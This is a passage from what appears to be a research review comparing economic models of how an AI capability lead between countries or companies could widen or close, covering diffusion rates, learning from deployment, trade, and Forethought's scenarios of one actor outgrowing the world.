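Even the fastest diffusion in Sytsma's simulations looks slow for AI models. There, diffusion alone takes at least 2.3 years to halve the technology gap, whereas followers have recently matched leading models in seven to nine months.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries racing to build advanced AI. In the model, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month, about four times Sytsma's highest rate. Gan did not measure this rate, but chose it to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. The follower takes longer than six months because there is less left to copy as it gets closer.

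If both countries do their own research at a steady pace, the gap in Gan's model settles at the difference between their research speeds divided by the diffusion rate. For example, if the leader advances by 1 unit a month and the follower's own research adds 0.2, the gap settles at about 7.5 units, or 7.5 months of the leader's progress. At Sytsma's fastest diffusion rate, it would settle at 32 months.

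If Sytsma had used Gan's rate for *r*, the share of combinations of *β* and *ρ* that widen the gap when hardware is plentiful would have fallen from about 85 per cent to 35. With *q* at 0.25, the hardware loop could not widen the gap even with the highest *β* and *μ* in the ranges.

A slower rate may still be reasonable for whole economies, because a country may need years to build data centres and reorganise its businesses around AI, while a laboratory can copy a training method in months. The two rates also apply to different measures of technology, so the comparison is rough.

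The strength of learning from deployment is just as uncertain. *Echo* (2026) argues that an AI product used in real workplaces encounters unusual tasks that don't appear on the internet, and that training on them gives its developer an advantage that attracts more users. *β* represents this kind of feedback. But the developers of such a system have an obvious reason to believe in this advantage. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), experience makes it cheaper for businesses to adapt a model to their needs but doesn't improve the underlying model. That would help the leader sell its AI without extending its technological lead.

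Whether a lead widens also depends on who gets the data. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) compares firms that learn only from their own products with firms that draw on a pool of everyone's experience. If rivals shared all their experience, deploying more AI would improve everyone's technology without widening the gap. The paper's results also depend on how long firms keep learning from additional use, whereas Sytsma's *β* never declines.

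### Constant rates, human labour and trade

Because the rates are constant, a gap that starts to widen in Sytsma's model never stops. With *r* at −0.5 and no other feedback, a leader whose technology started 65 per cent better would be about 440 times ahead after five years and 10³² times ahead after ten. Sytsma notes that copying might get easier as the gap grows. Fewer leads would then widen, and those that did would stop at some very large but finite size. Burtsev similarly expects an intelligence explosion to fade if research becomes hard enough.

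Sytsma's derivation of the −0.5 also seems to have a problem. The calculation gives how many log units a year an automated leader would pull away, but the model multiplies that number by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. For larger leads, the model makes the gap grow faster than the calculation supports.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every job and that its developers keep it under control. If people remained necessary for some work, adding more AI would raise income by less, especially while AI did only a small share of the work. Sytsma finds that this would change how quickly a gap appears and could in some circumstances widen it, but would not rule out dominance.

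The model also leaves out trade, which may matter more. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a world in which larger economies grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to get permanently ahead this way. It would also have to replace imports such as chipmaking equipment, or have enough bargaining power to keep buying them.

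Trade also spreads technology. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, which might then build advanced robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An alliance that excluded its rivals might manage this more easily than one country.

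Sytsma's results can't be applied directly to companies either. AI companies in the same country can hire each other's staff, which probably makes diffusion faster. They can also raise money from investors before they have much income, so a follower with lower revenue may still be able to buy hardware. But Forethought points out that a company can coordinate its own decisions better than a country can, and may find it easier to refuse sales that would help its rivals.

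Forethought thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires a trillion dollars' worth of factories and robots. If these could double every month, they would be worth 512 trillion dollars after nine months, more than the roughly 400 trillion dollars of physical capital in the rest of the world. Forethought estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though it later judged faster growth more plausible if the company had already gone through an intelligence explosion in software. The government would also have to allow this.
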